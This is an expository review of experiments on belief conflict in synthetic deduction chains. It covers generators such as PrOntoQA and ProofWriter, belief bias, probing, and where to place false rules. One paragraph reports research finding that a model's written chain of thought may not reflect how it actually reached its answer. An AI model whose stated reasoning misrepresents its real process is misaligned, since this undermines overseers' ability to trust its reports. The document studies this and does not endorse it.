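# Belief Conflict at Intermediate Steps and at the Final Conclusion of Synthetic Deduction Chains

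## Deduction chains, beliefs and why the position of a conflict matters

A synthetic deduction chain is a short logic problem in which each conclusion becomes a premise for the next. A computer program writes the problem and its correct step-by-step solution, so researchers can compare the reasoning of a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, with that solution line by line. Some of these problems include a statement that contradicts what the model has learned about the world, such as "all cats are birds", and the model has to reason from it anyway.

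A conflict with belief can occur at an intermediate step or in the final conclusion, and the two positions expose different errors. No published experiment appears to vary the position alone, so its effect has to be inferred from experiments that also changed other things.

### One chain in three versions

Suppose the prompt (the text a model receives) says that Fae is a cat and gives three rules: all cats are mammals, all mammals are vertebrates, and all vertebrates are animals. The question is whether Fae is an animal. The first rule makes Fae a mammal, the second makes Fae a vertebrate, and the third makes Fae an animal. Each application of a rule is a hop, and each hop's conclusion about Fae is a derived statement. The number of hops is the depth, here three, and the correct sequence of hops is the gold chain. Fae comes from PrOntoQA, a set of program-written problems that Saparov and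 He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*.

Every hop has the form called modus ponens. From ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), "everything that is f is g", and f(a), "a is f", it follows that g(a), "a is g". Recent models handle this form easily when nothing else interferes. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. The models were near perfect on patterns such as modus ponens, where textbook logic and everyday sense agree (it is raining; if it rains, the ground is wet; so the ground is wet).

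As a test of deduction, though, the chain about Fae has an obvious weakness. Any model that has learned that cats are animals can answer the question without touching the rules. A correct answer therefore says little about how the model got there. Changing one rule separates the two routes:

| | True rules | Intermediate conflict | Final conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given fact | Fae is a cat | Fae is a cat | Fae is a cat |
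| Hop 1 | All cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | **All cats are birds, so Fae is a bird** | All cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal |
| Hop 2 | All mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate | All birds are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate | All mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate |
| Hop 3 | All vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal | All vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal | **All vertebrates are plants, so Fae is a plant** |

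Both altered versions contain exactly one conflicting rule, shown in bold with the statement that follows from it. In the intermediate conflict, the chain includes a false statement but still reaches a true conclusion, because cats and birds are both vertebrates. This requires choosing the second rule carefully. If it had been "all birds have feathers", the next statement would have been that Fae has feathers, which is also false.

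Fae is invented, so a model has no prior beliefs about Fae. "Fae is a bird" conflicts with the model's beliefs only because the prompt has already introduced Fae as a cat.

### Validity, derivability and believability

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, whether or not the premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with an absurd conclusion: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. One such argument is that all popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resides there, so John Paul II is a pope. Each of these statements was true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because other people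 also live at the Vatican.

Validity is a property of a whole argument. The corresponding property of a single statement is derivability. A statement is derivable if it follows from the premises in the prompt, regardless of what is true in the real world. It is believable if it is true in the real world as the model knows it. Many papers call this "plausibility" instead. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, treat plausibility as simply being true or false of the actual world, but acknowledge that it could come in degrees.

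Derivability and believability vary independently, and the intermediate conflict in the table shows all four combinations. "Fae is a vertebrate" is derivable and believable. "Fae is a bird" is derivable but unbelievable. "Fae is a mammal" is believable but not derivable, because the prompt has no rule about mammals. "Fae is a plant" is neither. A model that writes "Fae is a mammal" at this point has made a deduction error, even though the statement is true of cats.

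People make this kind of mistake too. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked 24 undergraduates whether conclusions followed from short passages. The students accepted 92% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 46% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 92% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 8% when it was not. Validity made a visible difference only when the conclusion was hard to believe. Psychologists call this belief bias. A broader term is the content effect, the difference that believability makes to judgments of validity.

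*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found content effects in language models too, using newly written problems. In tests by Ozeki and colleagues, however, reasoning models mostly followed textbook logic when it conflicted with everyday sense. That conflict differs from one between a premise and a known fact, but the result is a reason to check older findings before applying them to newer models.

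### Why two premises are not enough

Most work on belief bias uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises and one conclusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a recent competition that used 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. The scoring divides a system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with its content effect. This design is good for testing whether belief interferes with logic, but much less useful for finding where in a deduction the interference occurs.

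If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must also be false, because true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. Two of the valid examples from Bertolazzi and colleagues illustrate this. In the first, all labradors are canines and all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines. Both premises and the conclusion are true. In the second, all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false, and so is the premise that all canines are cats. If a model rejects the second argument, the cause may be the false conclusion or the false premise that comes before it.

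A reviewer raised this problem with Evans and colleagues, who answered it using recordings of participants thinking aloud. Among participants who mentioned a premise before the conclusion, 70% correctly accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Evans and colleagues concluded that odd premises were not the main cause of the bias. This seems reasonable, but only about a third of the recordings for those problems followed that order, and the 30% who did not accept the arguments may well have had trouble with a premise.

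The other difficulty is that a syllogism has nothing between its premises and its conclusion. An experimenter can pair a false premise with a true conclusion (all cats are birds, all birds are animals, so all cats are animals), but the reasoner never has to state a falsehood and then build on it. A longer chain demands exactly that. Write s₀ for the given fact, rᵢ for the rule at hop i and sᵢ for the statement derived there, in a chain of depth d. If sᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ are both true, then sᵢ must be true as well. Two things follow:

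- The first false statement in a chain that starts from a true fact always sits at a conflicting rule.
- An intermediate conflict needs some false sᵢ with i < d and a true s_d, so it needs at least two hops.

Even in a longer chain, a false conclusion such as "Fae is a plant" requires a false rule. But a longer chain makes it possible to compare two versions that each contain one false rule and have the same number of hops, with the unbelievable statement in the middle of one and at the end of the other.

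Some tests use longer chains but do not necessarily make this comparison. *CRiT-QA* (2026), for instance, keeps an original multi-step question but replaces every fact in the chain behind it with a counterfactual one. This shows whether a model can reason from counterfactual facts at all, but it cannot show which link caused an error because every link changes at once.

### Written reasoning and hidden states

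An experimenter can look for the trouble in two places. The easier one is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a coherent series of intermediate steps and elicits it by including worked examples in the prompt. For the problem about Fae, a good chain of thought is the gold chain written in sentences, which the experimenter can check one hop at a time.

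The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) review earlier work in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and argue that the two frequently diverge. Sometimes the answer is fixed before the model writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. One way to test for this is to replace the reasoning with dots or a misleading argument and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps it wrote.

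So researchers also look inside. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of processing stages called layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic. Leaving out some rescaling, a standard layer ℓ performs

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output)

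Here h_ℓ₋₁ is the previous layer's output. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) then transforms each token's vector separately. The result, h_ℓ, is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 hidden states for the word "bird" in "Fae is a bird", each a slightly revised version of the one before.

People can't interpret such a vector by looking at it, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. They run the model on many statements, save the hidden states, label each one (as believable or unbelievable, for example) and fit a formula such as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and g turns the result into a prediction. Training adjusts the numbers W and b but leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on statements that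 weren't used to train it, the hidden states contain information about the property.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap between correlation and cause as a main limitation of the method. A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for that, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

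In chains about cats, when all the rules are true, every derived statement is also believable, so a probe meant to detect derivability could be detecting believability instead. The statements "Fae is a bird" and "Fae is a mammal" separate the two labels. Probing might also help show whether models answer a multi-step question internally one hop at a time or go straight from the starting point to the end, which remains unclear according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026).

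### Three things a model can do at a conflict

In the intermediate conflict, where a rule states that all cats are birds, the model might fail at the conflicting hop. It starts correctly from "Fae is a cat", but then either writes "Fae is a mammal" or writes that cats are not birds and leaves the chain unfinished.

Another is a shortcut, where the model reaches the answer from world knowledge or surface cues and skips the hops in between. In the simplest case, it writes "Fae is a cat, so Fae is an animal". A shortcut can also come with an argument that looks logical. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such chains of thought on syllogisms, where the argument justified a believable conclusion that the premises did not support.

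The model may also recover, which means it leaves the gold chain and later returns to it. For example, it might write "Fae is a mammal", go back to the rule in the prompt, correct this to "Fae is a bird", and finish the chain.

When the conflict is intermediate, the final answer does little to distinguish these cases. Fae is an animal, so the shortcut and the recovery both give the correct answer. The model that failed at the hop can also reach it, since mammals are animals too. An experimenter who counts only correct answers could conclude that belief did no harm.

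With a final conflict, the question is whether Fae is a plant, and the correct answer is yes. A model that takes a shortcut through world knowledge answers no, which is scored as wrong. But a model that reasons correctly as far as "Fae is a vertebrate" and then rejects the last rule also answers no. The two can be distinguished only by their earlier steps, and the written steps may be misleading if the model committed to its answer in advance. Recovery is also harder to observe because there is no later hop at which to rejoin the gold chain, so the model has to catch the error in the conclusion itself before it answers.

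## Generating chains with controlled depth and distractor rules

The program that generates a deduction problem also generates its gold chain, but the chain is useful only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the answer. Preventing such clues is harder than generating the chain, and it accounts for most of the design of these generators.

### How PrOntoQA builds a problem

PrOntoQA, the generator by Saparov and He, makes each problem in four steps:

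1. It draws an ontology, a small hierarchy in which each concept is a kind of the next (cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals). The hierarchy is linear, meaning that it never branches, and has 3 to 10 concepts. A concept can also have a property, such as being warm-blooded.
2. It picks a starting concept at random and assigns an individual to it, as in "Fae is a cat". It then walks up the hierarchy, applying modus ponens once per hop, and stops at the target number of hops. The last hop can end at a concept or at a property.
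3. It turns every link and property in the hierarchy into a sentence, with small variations in wording ("all cats are carnivores", "every cat is a carnivore").
4. It writes a true-or-false query. Half the time the query states the conclusion of the proof and half the time it states the negation, so neither answer is the better guess.

In one published example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The query is whether Fae is not herbivorous, which takes two hops to answer. The prompt also contains rules about mammals, vertebrates and animals, but the answer doesn't depend on them.

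Saparov and He varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5), the order of the rules and the type of ontology. An invented ontology uses made-up concepts, as in "wumpuses are impuses". A true one comes from three hierarchies they wrote by hand. A false one arranges real concept names at random, which produces rules like "all mammals are cats" but doesn't control where the false rules appear.

Each prompt included eight worked examples, and each combination of settings had 400 problems. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a margin of about seven. To detect a smaller effect of conflict position, an experimenter would need more problems, or matched pairs that differ only in where the conflict occurs.

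### The order of the rules

PrOntoQA can list the rules bottom-up, from the most specific concept to the most general, or top-down, in the reverse order. The gold chain uses the rules in bottom-up order. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, handled three-hop problems fairly well but fell to chance on five-hop problems with top-down rules.

In either fixed order, a rule's position in the chain determines its position in the prompt. If the rules run bottom-up, for example, a false rule at the last hop appears later in the prompt, and closer to the query, than a false rule at the first hop. If the model handled the two cases differently, the cause could be the rule's position in the chain or its position in the prompt.

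Shuffling the rules breaks this link. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shuffles both the rules and the candidate answers in ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems for training models. For a small set of problems, it is safer to assign the orders deliberately, so that early and late hops appear equally often at each place in the prompt.

### Distractor rules and forks

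Saparov and He found that without distractors, InstructGPT almost always picked the correct label. Suppose Sally is a cat and the query is whether Sally is a vertebrate. Only one rule in the prompt mentions vertebrates, and it has the form "every … is a vertebrate" or "every … is not a vertebrate". A model can find that rule, check whether it contains "not", and answer without working out whether the rule applies to Sally.

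They fixed this by adding a concept from outside the hierarchy and giving it the opposite property. If the chain uses "every mammal is a vertebrate", the program might insert "every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random place. The prompt then contains both the property and its negation, and only the chain from Sally to mammals shows which one applies.

A weaker cue can remain if the distractor's concept appears in only one rule. In one published problem, Alex is a zumpus and the query is whether Alex is hot. The chain ends with "every dumpus is not hot", and the distractor is "every yumpus is hot". Dumpuses also appear in two other rules, but yumpuses appear nowhere else, so a model could avoid the distractor by ignoring the concept that occurs only once. Adding a few more rules about the distractor's concept would remove this difference.

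A disconnected rule like the one about yumpuses never applies to Alex. At a fork, both rules apply, but one leads away from the goal. Once the chain has established that Alex is a dumpus, "every dumpus is not hot" finishes the problem, but "dumpuses are vumpuses" is an equally valid next step. InstructGPT took the second rule, correctly derived that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus, ran out of rules, made one up and eventually gave the wrong answer. Saparov and He call this wrong turn a misleading step, and it was the most common first departure from the gold chain in the largest model's incorrect proofs.

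A fork at the conflicting hop, where two rules apply to the same category, makes a belief experiment harder to interpret. Suppose the prompt contains the false rule "all cats are birds" and the true rule "all cats are pets". A model that concludes "Fae is a pet" may be avoiding the false rule, or it may have chosen the wrong branch for reasons unrelated to belief. The experimenter can only estimate how often these unrelated errors occur by putting similar forks at hops without a conflict.

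A generator can also leave out forks. The one in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) defines each predicate (a property or relation) with a single rule, so a reasoner working backwards from the query never enters an unsuccessful branch. This makes the chain cleaner but removes any need to choose between rules.

ScaleLogic adds up to five distractor rules per problem and requires at least one side of each to consist only of new predicates:

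- If the conclusion is new, the rule may apply, but it leads to a dead end. An example is "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is small", where no other rule mentions being small.
- If the condition is new, nothing in the prompt can trigger the rule.

Neither type can create a second route to the answer.

Distractor rules can make problems much harder, mainly for reasons other than the extra text. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with 0 to 20 distractor rules. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 77% with no distractors to 50% with 20. Padding the distractor-free problems with about the same amount of irrelevant text lowered its accuracy only to 76%. Adding distractors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy only from 99.7% to 98.8%. For models this strong, distractors are mainly useful for blocking shortcuts.

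### When a distractor's believability gives away the answer

When the rules use real concepts, each distractor is true or false in the real world, which can create a new shortcut. If the program always chooses true distractors, then in every problem with a false final rule, that rule is the only false one about the queried property. A model could find the false rule and follow it without tracing the chain.

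The way to prevent this is to vary the two rules independently. Suppose the chain has shown that Fae is a mammal and the query is whether Fae is a vertebrate:

| Rule in the gold chain | Distractor rule | Correct answer | Result of trusting the more believable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mammal is a vertebrate (true) | No insect is a vertebrate (true) | Yes | No help |
| Every mammal is a vertebrate (true) | No fish is a vertebrate (false) | Yes | Right |
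| No mammal is a vertebrate (false) | Every fish is a vertebrate (true) | No | Wrong |
| No mammal is a vertebrate (false) | Every insect is a vertebrate (false) | No | No help |

If all four rows are equally common, comparing the believability of the two rules is no better than guessing. Answering from world knowledge alone (cats are vertebrates, so yes) also scores 50%, but all the errors fall in the last two rows, which is the belief effect the experiment is designed to detect. The rows also have to be equally common within each type of conflict, intermediate and final, or the distractors could produce a difference between the two types.

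*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), an older collection of problems, shows how much an unbalanced cue can matter. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) found in *Certify What You Plant* that 96% of the ProofWriter test statements that contradict the premises contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from them. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation scores 94.5%. In one of their training experiments, Juran and colleagues removed a similar cue by negating half of the examples for each label at each depth, and believability can be balanced in the same way.

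### Invented names and parallel worlds

When concepts are invented, a model can't rely on world knowledge to decide whether wumpuses are impuses, so it has to use the rule. ScaleLogic replaces each predicate with a random five-letter string, drawn again for every problem, so that a model can't learn associations with particular invented words during training.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, use renaming to measure how much knowledge helps. They built two sets of documents from the same facts, one with real names and one with invented names of the same type. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each world has about 1,200 matching multi-step questions. The "knowledge advantage gap" is

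KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is performance with real names and P_S is performance with synthetic ones. Giving models access to the documents improved their scores, but the gap remained.

SynthWorlds renames people, places and organisations but keeps general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. That would not be enough for the chains about Fae, which involve beliefs about cats and birds in general. The experimenter has to rename the concepts to remove those beliefs, as PrOntoQA does.

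Invented names also don't create a conflict, because they leave the model with nothing to contradict. Their value for studying conflict is as a baseline. If A is accuracy, then

A_true − A_false = (A_true − A_invented) + (A_invented − A_false)

The first bracket estimates how much true beliefs help, and the second estimates how much false rules hurt. An experiment with only true and false chains measures only the sum of the two. The split assumes that invented words are no harder to work with than familiar ones, which may not hold for every model.

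Even a change of topic can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues wrote problems with identical logical structures about food, animals, universities and mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking solved 97% of the university problems but only 78% of the mathematical ones. In one mathematical problem it got wrong, a premise stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model used the outside fact that Mersenne numbers (numbers of the form 2ⁿ − 1) are odd to reach a conclusion that the premises did not support. It therefore makes sense to build true and false chains from the same concepts wherever possible, so that a difference between them doesn't come from the vocabulary.

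*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks for outside knowledge by asking models each question without its premises. On FOLIO, a set of hand-written problems, models answered 40.0% correctly, against 33.3% by chance. On LogiQA 2.0, another hand-written set, they answered 52.1% correctly, against 25% by chance. They showed no advantage over chance on the JustLogic dataset, which fills its arguments with randomly chosen real sentences, most of which turn out false in context.

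The same check would be useful in a belief-conflict experiment, with the given fact left in place. A model told only that Fae is a cat should do well on true chains and intermediate conflicts, perform at chance on invented chains, and do badly on final conflicts. If it doesn't, the problems aren't creating the intended conflict.

### What other generators control

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, which works in the opposite direction from PrOntoQA. It draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules (such as "big people are rough") at random, derives everything that follows, and then selects questions at the required depth. Depth is the number of levels in the shallowest proof. The experimenter can choose the depth but has little control over the steps in the proof.

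RuleTaker also makes a closed-world assumption, under which any statement the premises don't prove counts as false. ProofWriter adds an open-world version with a third answer, "unknown". The difference matters for intermediate conflicts. If the prompt makes Fae a bird and has no rule about mammals, then "Fae is a mammal" is false in a closed world but unknown in an open one.

ProofWriter also lists every proof of each answer, and Tafjord and colleagues report that some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Questions with many proofs are poorly suited to studying where a belief conflict occurs, since an unbelievable statement may be in the middle of one proof and absent from another.

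*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) presents FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), which builds the proof first and lets the user choose the deduction rules, the depth and the amount of branching. Many of FLD's distractors closely resemble the rules the proof needs. For example, a distractor for "if A and B, then C" might be "if A and C, then B". FLD fills in A, B and C with random statements, so beliefs about the world neither help nor interfere.

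PrOntoQA-OOD extends PrOntoQA to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Width in the table below is roughly the number of conditions or alternatives that the rules combine.

| Generator | Depth | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 0–5 | Negation, relations between individuals |
| ProofWriter | 0–5 | Closed or open world |
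| PrOntoQA | 1, 3 or 5 | Rule order; invented, true or false rules |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 2–5 | Six types of deduction rule, width 2–5 |
| FLD | Any | Deduction rules, branching, number of distractors |
| QMFOL | 5–20 | Width 5–20, 0–20 distractors, topic |
| ScaleLogic | Any | Five levels of logical complexity, number of candidate answers |

Newer generators offer longer chains and finer control over distractors, and *LogiNumSynth* (2025) offers similar features for problems that mix logic with arithmetic. But PrOntoQA is still unusual in letting users choose whether the rules are true, false or invented, which makes it the most natural starting point for studying belief conflicts.

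As another control, *DeduCE* (2025) gives the model the first k steps of the correct chain and separately varies how many hops remain. To study a belief conflict, an experimenter could supply every step before the conflicting hop. If the model still failed there, an earlier mistake could not be the cause.

### Whether a problem needs all of its hops

A generator's depth setting describes the proof the program built, but a model may find a shorter one. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every possible proof contains it, and they counted the mandatory steps in existing problems. ProofWriter's depth-5 problems have 4.7 on average, while those in FLD×2, the successor to FLD, have only 2.1.

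ProverQA, from *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), builds problems backwards from a goal and checks their logic with an automated theorem prover. Juran and colleagues found that 54% of its hard problems could be solved with fewer premises than they included. If the false rule is one of the unnecessary premises, the model can solve the problem without having to reason through the conflict.

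Depth can also mean different things in different generators. JustLogic counts the total number of arguments in a proof, including those on separate branches. Only 2.1% of its problems with seven arguments contain a chain of seven consecutive steps.

Even a simple chain can be proved in more than one way. A reasoner can combine "all A are B" and "all B are C" into "all A are C" before applying the result to the individual. Logicians call this combination hypothetical syllogism. Juran and colleagues show that when it is allowed, a chain of five modus ponens steps has 42 different proofs, and no step is mandatory.

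By the same counting, the three-hop chain in which all cats are birds has five proofs, three of which never state that Fae is a bird. In one of these, the reasoner combines "all cats are birds" with "all birds are vertebrates", concludes that all cats are vertebrates, and applies that to Fae. All five proofs need the false rule "all cats are birds". An intermediate conflict can therefore force a model to use that rule without forcing it to write "Fae is a bird". Worked examples that spell out every hop make the model more likely to write that statement, but a chain that combines the rules is still valid.

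The right depth also depends on the model. Juran and colleagues built problems in which every planned step is mandatory. With both models set to low reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 89% correct on problems with one to three steps to 10% on those with 13 or more, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved them all. A conflict can't lower a score that is already near zero, and it may not cause any errors on chains that are very easy for the model. It is therefore worth testing invented chains first to choose a depth where the model makes some mistakes but still solves most problems.

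## Placing the false rule and checking what else changes with it

After choosing the depth, the experimenter has to decide which rule to make false and whether the chain should end in a true or a false conclusion. These choices are separate, because a false rule at the first or last hop can lead to either kind of conclusion.

Existing generators don't offer both choices. PrOntoQA places the false rules in its false ontologies at random. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CounterLogic problem set, which lengthens chains by inserting only true statements, so the false link comes last in its example.

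### Four chains with one false rule each

The four chains below all start from "Fae is a cat" and have three hops. Each contains one false rule, shown in bold.

| | Dog chain | Insect chain | Plant chain | Carnivore chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rule | Early | Early | Late | Late |
| Ending | True | False | False | True |
| Hop 1 | **All cats are dogs**, so Fae is a dog (false) | **All cats are insects**, so Fae is an insect (false) | All cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | All cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal |
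| Hop 2 | All dogs are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | All insects are arthropods, so Fae is an arthropod (false) | All mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate | All mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate |
| Hop 3 | All mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate | All arthropods are invertebrates, so Fae is an invertebrate (false) | **All vertebrates are plants**, so Fae is a plant (false) | **All vertebrates are carnivores**, so Fae is a carnivore |

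As before, a statement about Fae counts as true if it is true of cats in general.

The dog chain is an intermediate conflict, and the insect and plant chains are final conflicts. The carnivore chain is neither, because every statement derived in it is true. Its last rule is false, since rabbits are vertebrates that eat plants, but cats are carnivores. A model can therefore be given a false rule without having to write a false statement about Fae.

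### Two constraints on one false rule

A chain of n hops starts from a true fact s₀, and rule rᵢ leads from statement sᵢ₋₁ to statement sᵢ. A true rule applied to a true statement always produces another true statement, so if sᵢ is false and rᵢ is true, sᵢ₋₁ must be false.

**A false conclusion needs at least one false rule.** If every rule is true, the truth of s₀ carries through each hop to sₙ.

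**If the only false rule is at hop k and the conclusion is false, every derived statement from hop k onward is false.** Every rule after hop k is true. So if k < n, sₙ₋₁ must be false because rₙ is true and sₙ is false, and the same argument works backwards to sₖ. The statements before hop k are true, by the reasoning in the first proof, so the chain has exactly n − k + 1 false derived statements.

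When the conclusion is false, moving the false rule earlier also adds unbelievable statements. The insect chain has three and the plant chain has one. In a five-hop chain, moving the false rule from the last hop to the first raises the number from one to five.

True endings allow more freedom. The false statements still form an unbroken run starting at hop k, because once the chain returns to a true statement, the remaining true rules keep it there. But the run can be shorter, and sometimes there is no run at all. These are the possible numbers of unbelievable derived statements in a three-hop chain:

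| Position of the false rule | True ending | False ending |
|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Hop 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Hop 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the false rule is at hop 1, at least one derived statement must conflict with belief, because someone who knows that "all cats are dogs" is false cannot believe "Fae is a dog" when Fae is a cat. If the false rule is at hop 3 and the conclusion is true, none of the derived statements conflict with belief, because the statement derived at that hop is the conclusion itself.

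### Comparisons that survive the constraints

Among the original four chains, neither pair with the same kind of ending can isolate the effect of position, because the chains in each pair also differ in how many unbelievable statements they contain. The insect and plant chains both end in a false conclusion, but one has three unbelievable statements and the other has one. The dog and carnivore chains both end in a true conclusion, but only the dog chain has an unbelievable statement.

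The dog and plant chains have the same depth and the same number of false rules and unbelievable statements, so an experimenter can use them to compare an intermediate conflict directly with a final one. But a model that ignores the rules and answers from world knowledge gets the dog chain right and the plant chain wrong, so a difference in final accuracy doesn't show that the later hop was harder. The experimenter would have to check whether the model writes "Fae is a dog" in the first chain and "Fae is a plant" in the second. Even then, the two statements aren't fully comparable, because only the plant statement is also the answer to the question.

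Three other pairs isolate a single question more cleanly:

| Question | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hop matter? | **Cats are dogs**, dogs are mammals, mammals are vertebrates | Cats are mammals, **mammals are birds**, birds are vertebrates |
| Does the ending matter after an early false rule? | **Cats are beagles**, beagles are dogs, dogs are mammals | **Cats are beagles**, beagles are dogs, dogs are canines |
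| Does the ending matter after a late false rule? | Cats are mammals, mammals are vertebrates, **vertebrates are carnivores** | Cats are mammals, mammals are vertebrates, **vertebrates are herbivores** |

In the top row, both versions have one false rule, one unbelievable statement and the same true conclusion. They differ only in the position of the conflict (hop 1 or hop 2) and the number of hops left after it. The last hop can't be included in this comparison, because a false rule there either produces no unbelievable statement, if the conclusion is true, or makes the answer itself unbelievable, if the conclusion is false. An experiment with one false rule therefore can't separate the effect of the conflict coming last from the effect of it being in the answer.

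In the middle row, the two versions share the same false rule and differ only in the last rule, which says that dogs are mammals in one version and that dogs are canines in the other. Both of these rules are true, but a cat is a mammal and not a canine, so the conclusion is unbelievable only in the canine version. This raises the number of unbelievable statements from two to three.

The bottom row replaces "plants" with "herbivores" so that its rule, "All vertebrates are herbivores", is false in the same way as "All vertebrates are carnivores". A late false rule with a true ending is always an overgeneralisation. In this example, cats are both vertebrates and carnivores, so at least some vertebrates are carnivores. "All vertebrates are plants" isn't true of any vertebrate, so a model might reject it for being more absurd, regardless of the ending.

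The experimenter can go further by using each of these rules with two animals:

| Given fact | All vertebrates are carnivores | All vertebrates are herbivores |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Believable ending | Unbelievable ending |
| Fae is a rabbit | Unbelievable ending | Believable ending |

Each rule now appears equally often with each kind of ending. If a model makes more errors with the word "herbivores", or is more likely to reject one of the rules, that affects both kinds of ending equally. Any remaining difference would have to come from the combination of animal and ending, which determines whether the conclusion is believable.

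### Adding hops or a second false rule

When a chain of n hops ends in a true conclusion, its single unbelievable statement can be at any hop from 1 to n − 1. A three-hop chain therefore gives two positions to compare, and a five-hop chain gives four. Four positions are enough to show whether errors rise steadily as the conflict moves later or increase only near one end.

For false endings, depth, position and the number of unbelievable statements are tied together by the formula n − k + 1. At a fixed depth, position determines the number. If the depth can vary, the experimenter can keep the number constant: a false rule at hop 1 of 3 and a false rule at hop 3 of 5 both produce three unbelievable statements. The five-hop chain is harder anyway, so each depth needs its own chain with only true rules. Writing A for accuracy, the comparison is between

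A_true,3 − A_false,3 and A_true,5 − A_false,5

This correction assumes that the extra hops reduce accuracy by the same amount whether or not the chain contains a conflict. It fails if a model's accuracy is close to perfect or close to chance at either depth.

A second false rule removes the need to change the depth, because it can break up the run of false statements. Consider these two chains:

- **Cats are dogs**, dogs are mammals, **mammals are insects**.
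- Cats are mammals, **mammals are birds**, **birds are insects**.

Both chains have two false rules and two unbelievable statements, and both conclude that Fae is an insect. They differ in whether the first conflict is at hop 1 or hop 2. The drawback is that the first conflict may change how the model handles the second. A model that has accepted that cats are dogs may be more likely to accept any statement that follows, or less likely. The conflicts are also adjacent in one chain but separated by a true step in the other.

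It isn't clear how much the number of false statements matters. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from models acting as judges. The judges saw an answer and a chain of reasoning into which the experimenters had inserted counterfactual statements. Inserting more statements had no consistent effect on whether the judges accepted the answer, but the position of the statements had a clear effect. In one condition, the open model Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of answers when the statements came at the beginning and 86% when they came at the end. Judging finished reasoning is a different task from deducing a conclusion, so these results don't justify leaving the number of false statements uncontrolled.

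### An experiment that moved the conflict between hops

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, came closest to varying the position of the false rule. They trained small language models from scratch on an artificial world of randomly linked entities, until the models could combine two stored facts to answer a question. They then fine-tuned the models on questions that each included a premise. The premise overrode the first of the two facts in a third of the questions, overrode the second in another third, and was unrelated to the question in the rest.

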